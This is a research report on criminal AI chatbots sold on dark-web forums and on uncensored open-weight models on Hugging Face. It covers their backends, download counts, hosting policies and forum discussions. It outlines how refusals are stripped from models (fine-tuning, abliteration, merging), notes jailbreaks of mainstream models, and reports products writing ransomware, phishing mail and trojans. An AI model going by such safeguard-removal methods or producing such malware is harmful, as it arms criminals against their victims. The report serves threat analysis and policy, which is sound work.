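Google found that the seller had built the service from several open-source programs on top of commercial models, according to Tom's Hardware. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that criminals supply such services with stolen API keys, the passwords programs use to reach a hosted model.

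### Products with an unknown backend

Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT in 2025 but did not establish what either ran on. WormGPT 4 wrote a script that would encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer, with an option to send stolen files out through the anonymity network Tor. Unit 42 calls the script functional but rudimentary. WormGPT 4 also wrote a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours before the price doubled. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers.

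KawaiiGPT wrote a phishing email from an invented bank, a script for moving from one computer on a network to another, and a program for stealing saved emails. Its developer claimed more than 500 registered users and said he had built his own model. There are hints, but no proof, that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper, a program that sends requests to a model elsewhere. Unit 42 usually had it running on a Linux computer in less than five minutes, which is easier to explain if it is a wrapper. The developer's weekly update to users also listed running costs and mentioned work involving Grok and Claude.

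Both tests show that the products will answer some malicious requests, but a handful of successful requests can't establish how often they refuse. The quality of the code also needs a separate test. According to Digital Watch, Unit 42's Andy Piazza told reporters that much of the malware such tools produced in internal tests was still detectable and less advanced than code from some recent AI-assisted attacks.

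### Ordinary open models in disguise

Leaked source code can reveal more about a product than a conversation with it. In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published an analysis of the code behind one service, which they did not name. *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), from the Russian publisher Открытые системы, reports that the code contained an open-weight Mistral model with a system prompt telling it to act as an AI without restrictions. The service based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The seller had also advertised automatic scanning for open network ports and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither function existed. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes the product as little more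 than a way to retell public material.

More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200, roughly 5%, had paid. If the same share of the 19,000 users in the alleged WormGPT leak had paid, that website would have had about 950 paying customers. This is only a rough illustration of how far registrations can exceed sales, because the two services may have attracted very different people.

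Sophos had much less information when it examined Luciferus. Markovic reports that its researchers found the product on the forum Exploit on 24 August 2026, where an account that had joined in April offered three subscriptions for $35, $55 and $75 a month. The product's website gave the tiers different names and charged $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Only the forum advertisement offered a private model trained on the buyer's data. Sophos could not explain the discrepancy.

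The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Sophos could not verify this. Its researchers thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. The test supports the claim that Luciferus will answer a direct request for malware, but one request isn't enough to establish how reliably it does so, and the researchers did not run the code to see whether it works.

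### Do sellers rent their models or run them?

Sophos considers Luciferus more stable than a jailbroken mainstream model because it appears to rely on a local, uncensored one. A jailbreak can stop working whenever the model's developer changes its safeguards. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* sorts most products into wrappers, resold access and fakes, none of which are self-hosted. It describes custom-trained criminal models as extremely rare and concludes that the market rents its intelligence "from the legitimate AI industry".

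ThreatDown, a security company, reached this view partly by mapping four storefronts in June 2026: Xanthorox, Kriminal, DadGPT and a site using the WormGPT name. Its researchers read the code each site sent to visitors' browsers, the headers that list which outside services a page may contact, and the public records that connect a site's name to its servers and security certificates. Across the four sites, they found links to AI suppliers including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. They also found links to ordinary web companies such as Cloudflare and Vercel.

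This method can reveal a supplier that the seller would rather hide, and it doesn't rely on the chatbot's description of itself. But a link to a supplier doesn't show that the supplier's model answered a customer's request, or how many requests it received. A link to Cloudflare shows only that the seller uses its web services. Links to DeepSeek and Alibaba are also hard to interpret, because both companies publish open-weight models and also serve models from their own computers.

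Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats* emphasizes self-hosting more. Based on a computer analysis of posts in forums and closed chat channels, it describes individual offenders running their own tools in the first half of 2026, who have less need to buy a service or ask for help on a forum. In *LLMs & Ransomware*, SentinelOne also reports growing interest in open models that criminals can run locally, and expects these models to become the default for more capable ransomware groups.

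Much of this disagreement comes from where the companies looked. ThreatDown mapped websites that sell access, so its sample excluded offenders who run free models at home and would tend to understate self-hosting. Flashpoint looked at posts, which may include those offenders but may also overstate self-hosting, because some sellers' claims are false. Xanthorox's seller, for example, advertised self-hosting while using Google's models.

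In the same publication, ThreatDown describes a rental market and warns that malicious AI is moving offline, citing thousands of freely downloadable uncensored models as evidence. It compares GhostGPT, at $50 a week, with a free model run on the offender's own machine, and considers the free model the easy choice. Both claims can be true if most of the remaining sellers rent out their models while more offenders do without a seller.

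The tests of individual products since 2024 are too few to be conclusive, but their results are more mixed than those from 2023. The products tested include those above and Nytheon AI, a dark web platform that Cato Networks (2025) investigated by examining its code and network traffic. It offered a suite of uncensored models for tasks such as writing code, translating documents and reading text in images.

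| Product | Backend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT bot, October 2024 | Mixtral, open-weight | System prompt and technical details |
| WormGPT bot, February 2025 | Grok, hosted by xAI | Answers and system prompt |
| Nytheon AI | Several uncensored models | Code and network traffic |
| Xanthorox | Commercial models, including Gemini | Confirmed by Google |
| WormGPT 4 | Unknown | None |
| KawaiiGPT | Unknown, perhaps a wrapper | Quick installation; developer's update |
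| Kriminal, DadGPT and a WormGPT site | Not identified individually | Links to outside suppliers |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen | Low-confidence assessment by Sophos |
| Unnamed service | Mistral, open-weight | Leaked source code |

In 2023, only one of the seven services with a known backend used an open-weight model. Since then, researchers have found three products, and perhaps a fourth, that used open-weight or uncensored models, and two that clearly used a commercial one. The share using open-weight models has probably grown, but no one has drawn a random sample, and researchers tend to pick famous or newly advertised products. We can't use the 198 free projects in this comparison because they came from two sites that supplied the models themselves, so a search there would never have found a seller running his own.

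None of the later tests gives the share of products that are fake either. ThreatDown lists fakes as one of its three groups but doesn't count them. A study that examines only working products leaves fakes out, so it would miss any change in how many sellers take the money without delivering a working product.

There are practical reasons to expect more sellers to host their own models. Sancho and colleagues thought sellers had little choice but to jailbreak commercial models, because the ones they could host themselves were not as good. Positive Technologies now estimates that open-weight models are 5 to 13 months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, according to *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. A seller who accepts that delay no longer has to worry about a frontier lab closing his account, though one who advertises the newest capabilities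 still runs that risk.

Even a seller confirmed to use an open-weight model may not run it himself. The evidence on the Mixtral bot, the Mistral service and Luciferus doesn't show whose computers ran the models. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models, and OpenRouter's appearance on ThreatDown's map suggests that criminal sellers use such services. Like a customer of Venice.ai, a seller who does this is beyond the control of the model's developer but still depends on the company that serves the model.

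## How many uncensored open models exist, and who spreads them

A seller who wants an open-weight model without refusals rarely has to alter one himself, because other people publish altered models for free, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Since 2025, four studies have counted the uncensored models there. Their totals differ by thousands because the researchers defined "uncensored" differently and many of the files are copies.

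### How people alter a model

Many altered models are made by fine-tuning. Some people train a model on harmful questions and answers until it gives such answers. Others take ordinary conversations, delete those in which a chatbot declines a request, and train on the rest. The remaining conversations need not contain anything harmful, so a hosting site would have trouble justifying a ban on them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 398 datasets with harmful material and 161 without refusals.

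A faster method, which enthusiasts call abliteration, needs no further training. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers found that refusals depend on those numbers shifting in one particular direction. Editing the weights to prevent this shift removes most of the model's ability to refuse.

Merging blends the weights of several models, for example an uncensored one and one that reasons well. The merged model's rate of compliance with harmful requests tends to fall between those of its parent models. One merged model complied with 58% of harmful requests, while its parents complied with 85% and 47%. Quantization compresses a model without removing its refusals, so quantizing an uncensored model only repackages it.

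To measure these effects, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested 12 randomly chosen models per method, and the models they came from, on 55 harmful requests.

| Method | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct suppression of refusals | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Quantization | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Merging and quantization changed little because most of the starting models were already uncensored. The researchers counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so an evasive or rambling answer could pass. But two AI models also rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from below 2 to above 4 for both training and direct suppression, so most of the increase in compliance was probably real.

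In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) got similar results from a different test. Twenty altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the model had complied. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as models with 70 billion, so a buyer doesn't need expensive hardware to avoid refusals.

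In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, uncensored models complied most often with requests about malware (89%) and less often with requests for hateful or violent text (53%). Neither study checked whether the output worked.

### Four counts of different things

| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
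| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages with keywords that suggest weaker safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Deliberately altered models, with copies counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models that carry one of five labels, such as "uncensored" | 6,644 |

The first of these studies used the broadest definition. Its researchers collected 17,104 candidate models by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models. Many model descriptions were incomplete, so they also looked at how the models were related. A model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on harmful data, for example, is probably uncensored too. They trained a program on such relationships, and it classified 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

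That total includes base models, which have learned to continue a text but never had any refusal training for someone to undo. One is GPT-J, which the seller of the original WormGPT claimed to have used. Another is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most popular model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads. All 11,598 models together had about 179 million downloads, and about 40% of those were of seven models in their original versions from Mistral and EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-J. The download figures in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards someone has removed.

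The total also includes 8,647 compressed copies. The remaining 2,951 models are close in number to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found, but this is partly a coincidence. 10a Labs started its count in January 2024 and found about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, so it would have had only about 1,600 by July 2025. The older study has more because it includes base models, merged models and models from before 2024.

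10a Labs gives the best estimate of how many models people have deliberately altered to remove safeguards, because it separates originals from copies and leaves out models that never had safeguards. But it relied on GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and had no human check a sample, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of several thousand.

ThreatDown has the latest data but a lower total than the earlier studies because it counted only models that their publishers had labelled as uncensored. This method misses altered models whose names don't mention the change, and it includes any model that still refuses requests despite its label. Sokhansanj searched for a wider range of words, including "roleplay" and "unlock", which can also turn up unaltered models.

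The counts agree better on growth. Until November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. That month, a free tool reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found that the average number of new originals per month rose from 89 to about 338, and that the number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. ThreatDown's count of newly labelled models also jumped, from 89 in October to 254 in November, and peaked at 822 in April 2026. However, one of its five labels is the tool's name, so its figures would rise even if people only switched to the tool from another method.

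### Downloads are not users

ThreatDown reports that the 6,644 models it counted had 22 million downloads in 30 days. That figure can't be read as the number of people who downloaded them because, as Sokhansanj explains, Hugging Face publishes downloads for each model page but not for each user. Someone who loads the same model on a new rented server every morning adds 30 downloads in a month. Automated tests can add downloads much faster.

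ThreatDown's figure is also hard to reconcile with the older data. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million all-time downloads for 8,608 models as of September 2025, though about a tenth of the models had no download figures. ThreatDown found half as many downloads in a single month. Demand may have grown enormously, or automated systems may now be downloading a few models repeatedly. ThreatDown says too little about its method to tell which.

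Downloads can also understate use. One person can download a model and pass it on, or a company can download it once and serve it to thousands of customers. Such hosting seemed rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter. For comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, nearly as many as all the models in the study combined.

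### What people use the models for

Most uncensored models are for general chat or sexual content. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* sorted them by their publishers' tags and descriptions, and a model could be in several groups. About 44% were advertised for uncensored content in general, 30% for sexual or other adult role-play, and 20% for adult storytelling. Only 7% were advertised for unrestricted coding and 4% for offensive cybersecurity.

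The researchers also found 52 websites that ran on such models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Two of the seven directories they searched listed only sexual chatbots, which probably inflates the share of role-play. They found 32 relevant posts on three underground forums, including the instructions for building substitutes for WormGPT.

The evidence about applications on GitHub is harder to interpret. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious because they were intended for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling.

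The second study is older and much smaller, and the definitions differ, but the method may matter more. 10a Labs used one AI classifier and did not measure how often it was wrong. If it caught every malicious application but also flagged one harmless application in ten, about a third of the 411 would be false alarms. The study's categories are another reason for caution, because they contain only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, the other 145 of the 411 would have to come from categories such as general chatbots, where intent is harder to judge.

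Few of the applications seem to be popular. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of about seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again.

HitlerGPT, a case described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, shows how these models can be used for harassment and abuse. It is a free application that imitates Adolf Hitler. Its developer fine-tuned a very small base model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The researchers gave it 192 requests about Hitler and racial hatred, and it answered nearly all of them, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%. The developer did not have to overcome any safeguard, because the base model had never been trained to refuse requests.

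Muah.AI is a commercial service for erotic role-play with more than 14,000 active users, according to its page on the chat service Discord. Memberships cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, and others may have paid without saying so. The company renamed two uncensored open models, which hid their origin from customers, and also offered GPT-4 to those who paid more. Some users created characters for role-play that involved the sexual abuse of children. Muah.AI prohibits this and has begun removing such characters, but their creators have tried to disguise them.

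Muah.AI is sold for erotic role-play, so it isn't a criminal language model as defined here. But it shows that a company running an uncensored model can set rules and at least partly enforce them.

### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs distinguishes producers, who remove a model's refusals, from redistributors, who compress the result for ordinary computers and upload it again. It found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. It also found at least 1,011 redistributors, but three accounts made 52% of all the copies.

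The largest of the three made 36% of the copies by itself. Its process is mostly automated, and it takes requests from the public. The owner of the third-largest account describes himself as part of the same team, so two operations may be responsible for half of the copies. Uncensored models are a sideline for that third account, which has a collection of more than 26,000 models. Downloads are just as concentrated. Sokhansanj found that 61% came from five accounts and 86% from 20.

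Most of these accounts appear to belong to individuals or small groups, and neither study offers evidence that they work with criminals. According to 10a Labs, 57% of the uncensored models and copies are based on Western models and 38% on Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The most common sizes, between three and eight billion parameters, can run on gaming computers and laptops.

### What removing an account would achieve

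The figures from 10a Labs make it possible to compare what would happen if Hugging Face removed different accounts.

| Account removed | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A producer with one model | One original | On average, two or three copies |
| A producer with 192 models | 192 originals | About 1,800 copies by other people |
| The largest redistributor | 2,905 copies | The originals and 5,259 other copies |
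| The three largest redistributors | 4,205 copies | The originals and 3,959 other copies |

10a Labs concludes that removing producers barely reduces the supply and that the redistributors are the narrowest point in the chain. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because anyone can compress an original again while it is still online, and Hugging Face itself offers a service that does this. 10a Labs also doesn't report how many originals have copies only from the three big accounts. If most have copies from other accounts too, removing those three would change little.

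Removal could still make the models less convenient to use, and some evidence suggests that convenience matters. Ollama is a program that downloads and runs open models from its own online library. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama users can install it with a single command. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, when Ollama's library was maturing, several months before the surge in new models. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the increase, but it suggests that a shortage of uncensored models hadn't been holding developers back.

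A beginner who can't find a ready-made uncensored model may give up, but a seller with paying customers has much more reason to spend an afternoon making one.

The account Triangle104 was a large redistributor. It had made 936 copies, 11% of the total, and chose many of its models by looking for words such as "uncensored". After 10a Labs collected its data, the account's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs calls this a removal but doesn't say who was responsible or why, so it may have been Hugging Face or the account's owner. It also says that copies are still in circulation but doesn't measure how many, so it's unclear how much harder the models became to find.

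The disappearance also affected lawful users. About a quarter of the account's output was other models. Its profile page, Triangle104's *Personal Merges*, listed compressed copies of Microsoft's ordinary Phi-3.5-mini model and a collection for IBM models.

Copies on other sites are better documented. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched five smaller hosting sites and found 3,826 of its 11,598 models there, or 33%. Most were on two Chinese sites, OpenCSG and ModelScope. The rest could still be on sites the paper didn't check or on people's own computers, but some may have been available only on Hugging Face.

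Users can also save models before a ban takes effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they did this when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced the ban in May and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. A ban without notice would have given them less time, but it would also have been harsher on people with lawful models.

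### What the hosting sites prohibit

Hugging Face has rules against many harmful uses but apparently none against uncensored models as such. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The ban clearly covers a program that makes malware, but whether it covers a general model that would write malware if asked is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists further bans on harassment, hate speech, sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors.

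Uploaders must also take steps in advance to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts, and it reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes. It could therefore act against uncensored models without rewriting its policy.

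*Consiglieres in the Shadow* says that, in practice, Hugging Face's moderators step in only after a user reports a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, such a report opens a public discussion that the uploader can see. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models in the study carried the warning "Not-For-All-Audiences", which doesn't prevent anyone from downloading them.

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) are much shorter. They require lawful use and forbid users from transmitting "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", but don't mention altered models.

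GitHub's rule on AI tools prohibits projects that are designed for, or encourage, making sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges this by a project's settings, instructions, marketing and links. HitlerGPT might break the rule if its developer promoted it for propaganda. The rule doesn't mention fraud or malware. Under a separate policy, GitHub allows malware and exploits for research and assumes good intentions. It intervenes when someone uses the site to directly support an unlawful attack, but even then it prefers temporary restrictions.

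Hugging Face appears to enforce its rules weakly, even for software that runs on its own computers. The site hosts Spaces, small applications that anyone can use in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had an AI model review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request. When the researchers asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a woman in an AI-made photograph, seven did so.

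They then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. In a week these Spaces received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. The applications make images rather than text, so the figures don't measure how people use uncensored language models. Hugging Face could intervene directly in such cases by switching off a Space. In August 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that a prototype could automatically find Spaces capable of making such images.

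Finding uncensored language models automatically also seems possible. The program behind *Consiglieres in the Shadow* correctly classified almost 99% of the models in a test set, but the researchers had labelled those models from their descriptions, without testing how they behaved. The program wrongly classed an ordinary Meta model as uncensored because the model's description warned about unpredictable output. A hosting site that used such a program to delete models would need an appeals process.

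It is harder to decide which models and applications a site should remove. Most people who use uncensored models appear to have lawful purposes. The reviewers in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found no malicious purpose in 94% of the GitHub applications, and some of the models are for medical questions or security work, where ordinary models often refuse to help. Deleting every altered model would take these away from lawful users, and criminals who had already saved copies could still use them.

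Action against applications would be easier to target than action against models. As 10a Labs points out, an application's instructions and features reveal much more about its purpose than a model's weights do. GitHub already judges AI projects by this kind of evidence, so it could extend its rule to tools openly built for fraud without restricting the models criminals use that lawful users also use.

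## What offenders say about these tools among themselves

Offenders who discuss AI on forums talk more about mainstream chatbots than about products made for crime, and they complain about both. Academics and security companies largely agree on this, but they disagree about how much AI is changing cybercrime. Two academic teams found limited benefits, while several companies describe rapid adoption.

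### The largest forum study

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. A computer program grouped the threads by topic to show changes over time, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely.

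The researchers drew 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, half of them after sorting the threads by topic. An open-weight language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary words and having AI write it. In the random threads, members used AI far more for other things, so the model's selection alone would have made vibe coding look much more common on the forums than it was.

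Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two scenarios. In the "stand-alone complex", named after a science fiction series, one person could use a ready-made package of AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) to run an operation that now depends on several specialised groups, such as one that breaks into computers and another that rents out networks of infected machines. In "vibercrime", offenders use AI for coding and routine administration, but the business stays organised as it is now. Skilled programmers handle more projects at once, and beginners produce a glut of fragile programs they don't understand.

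The activity on the forums looked more like a mild form of vibercrime. Skilled members used chatbots in place of web searches and cheat sheets. Beginners got little out of chatbots and did better with ready-made scripts. These scripts circulate on every forum, so a lack of programming skill had not been holding many offenders back. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw, and almost no talk of AI agents running servers or moving stolen money.

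AI mattered more in schemes that earn very little from each attempt and depend on volume. Members filled blogs with generated text to collect advertising revenue, ran social media bots, and used AI to write to the targets of romance scams. They still spent a lot of time editing the output so that the platforms wouldn't detect it. Some romance scammers thought AI was hurting their business because lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

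Criminal language models attracted more curiosity than use. Most posts about them asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, and the researchers saw no significant evidence that a beginner had learned to hack or built a working tool with one. Interest fell from early 2024, and WormGPT was only ever mentioned in fewer than 25 threads at a time. The self-described developers of one widely reported product wrote that anyone could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion by testing the products.

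Hughes and colleagues were more worried about harassment than about hacking. Sellers on the forums were already offering cheap AI-made nudes in 2023, one of them at $1 a picture. The researchers suggest tracking such prices as a rough measure of how well the safeguards on image models work, since people would have less reason to pay for images they could easily make themselves.

### Conversations on vetted forums

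CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covered XSS, Exploit and RAMP, which admit members by invitation or after vetting. Its data came from Flare Systems, a company that monitors forums and employs one of the three authors. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers checked summaries of these threads and kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They excluded threads about pornographic and non-consensual images, so the study provides little evidence about customers who want to abuse a particular person.

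Legal AI products came up in 61 of the conversations and criminal ones in 50. ChatGPT came up in 32, WormGPT in 13 and FraudGPT in nine. Members named 27 criminal products, 21 of them only once or twice. Some members mentioned WormGPT and FraudGPT to warn others that they were scams.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of curious experimentation, with a small core of innovators. Those innovators had more ideas for fraud than for malware. Their fraud ideas included chatbots that help scammers rehearse calls and software that suggests arguments while a scammer talks to a victim. Dupont told Help Net Security that he expected scammers to profit from AI sooner than malware writers, partly because organisations have AI-based defences that most individuals lack.

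### What the companies read

The Russian security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels (*Threat Zone 2026*, 2026). More than 77% of the posts were about getting around the restrictions on public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack (*Dark AI*, 2026).

Other companies describe selected posts without counting them. They include Sophos, ReliaQuest (in *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*) and Check Point Research (in *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026*, 2026). Selected posts can show that an opinion exists but not how common it is.

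| Source | What the researchers examined | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads, of which they read 3,203 closely | November 2022 to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 |
| Dupont and colleagues | 163 threads, some from vetted forums | January to July 2025 |
| BI.ZONE | More than 7,400 posts | Published June 2026 |
| Sophos | Selected posts | Published June 2026 |
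| ReliaQuest | Selected posts | Published June 2026 |
| Check Point Research | Selected posts | January and February 2026 |

### Mainstream models or their own

BI.ZONE's figures suggest that offenders strongly prefer mainstream models, but counting posts probably exaggerates that preference. Hughes and colleagues found that, after late 2024, a jailbreak for a mainstream model usually worked for only a few days or a week. People who rely on jailbreaks therefore have to keep asking for new ones, while someone with a working uncensored model has much less to ask about.

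ReliaQuest saw forum users moving to uncensored open-weight models. These users accept weaker results because the models behave predictably, keep requests private and don't depend on a company that might end the session. Check Point Research saw the same interest a few months earlier, but little success. Forum members estimated that a good unrestricted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train. Many users also found the free, ready-made uncensored models disappointing. One seller of hacking tools called running a local model "more of a burden than something productive".

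Later reports, from the summer of 2026, also indicate that offenders use mainstream models more. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require a lot of expertise and computing power. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says offenders most commonly use commercial models and calls self-hosting "more aspirational than practical". It adds that purchases of purpose-built criminal services peaked and then declined as buyers came to doubt their quality.

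These accounts can be compatible. An offender may want the privacy of his own model and still go back to Claude for a difficult task, and ReliaQuest notes that frontier models appeal to people who need better output. If other offenders are leaving because of safeguards, the labs are pushing some of them to weaker tools. ReliaQuest counts that as a success for the safeguards because it lowers the quality of what criminals can do with AI.

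BI.ZONE found that about 30% of the products sold as uncensored were public models with a jailbreak built in, and the other 70% were fine-tuned open models. That fits the tests of individual products, in which open-weight backends became more common after 2023. Subscriptions cost between $6 and $990 a month.

Some offenders want the best models without the restrictions. AI companies offer special accounts to vetted security teams, who need help with tasks that the ordinary service refuses. ReliaQuest found a seller who advertised such accounts for $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. Another forum member claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were genuine, but the interest in them suggests that vetting customers will work only if companies also monitor accounts after approving them.

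### Fear of being watched

Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied assumed that AI companies read their conversations. They agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they advised one another to remove names and other identifying details from their requests. One member told the others to treat every new chat as a summons to an investigator's office.

They also worried that a criminal service might be a police trap, or that its seller might have built in a way to steal whatever the customer stole, which is not a risk with a mainstream company's product.

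Fears about security made up 3.2% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded, compared with 8.8% for scepticism about AI's value. These fears may still influence the more careful offenders. Check Point Research lists privacy among the main reasons for self-hosting, along with avoiding moderation and account bans. Logging may therefore deter some people from using a lab's model for crime and push others to self-hosted models.

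### Complaints about quality and fraud

Forum members often complain that AI writes bad code. BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts had a sound design but important parts were broken, and the worst didn't run. Experienced attackers could repair them, but beginners usually couldn't. Check Point Research cites a similar result from the developers of RAPTOR, an open-source framework for security research. They found that commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about three cents per software flaw, while locally hosted models often wrote broken code.

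Offenders have a stake in what they say about AI, however. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that Sophos found hackers who feared losing work to AI. A person who writes malware for a living has a reason to tell customers that AI can't do it. One forum member in the Dupont study argued that malware needs human originality, then admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. Another advertised his program as not AI-generated. BI.ZONE also sees human-written code becoming a selling point. BI.ZONE's own tests are better evidence than these remarks, since it doesn't compete with AI for malware work.

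Fraud among sellers adds to the distrust. When somebody promoted Nytheon AI on XSS, one member compared the text to "an AI-generated press release for vaporware" and noted that the site seemed to be down. But Cato Networks examined a working version of Nytheon, so forum members can be wrong about which products are fake. Hughes and colleagues noticed more scams in the first half of 2026, mostly by people who pretended to resell access to Claude. Sophos found complaints about the seller of Apex AI in forums' dispute sections, although the parties seemed to have resolved them and he was still trading.

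Many sellers already cheat their customers. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could exploit buyers' distrust by flooding the forums with bogus products, so that buyers lose confidence in the real ones.

### Experienced users who teach beginners

Some forum members build their own tools instead of buying them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 posts about uncensored models among 16,106 listings from Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. Twenty of the posts promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught newcomers to build free substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. They recommended 60 models, and one user shared a complete script for a program he called DarkGPT.

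Twelve listings is a small number, though the search would have missed any guide that didn't name a model. But many people can read a single guide, and shutting down WormGPT's sellers would not remove the guide.

Sophos describes similar teaching on a wider range of subjects. Members who call themselves experienced share request templates and workflows, while others need help with basic setup. Since January 2026 Sophos has also seen more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists, which suggests the free guides are not enough for everyone. Hughes and colleagues think newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, so they think the role of jailbroken chatbots as hacking instructors is overstated.

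### Why the academics and the companies disagree

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* presents the study by Hughes and colleagues with the message "don't panic yet". Security companies sound more alarmed. BI.ZONE reports that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose by 93% in 2025 and tripled in early 2026. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) relays Check Point's warning about intrusions that AI carried out with little human direction.

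The companies and the academics disagree partly because they are describing different things. The companies' most alarming claims are about attacks, while the academics studied conversations. When the companies describe conversations, they mostly agree with the academics. BI.ZONE says AI can't make up for a novice's lack of skill, and Check Point Research says most forum members still type requests for malware into a chatbot as if it were a search engine.

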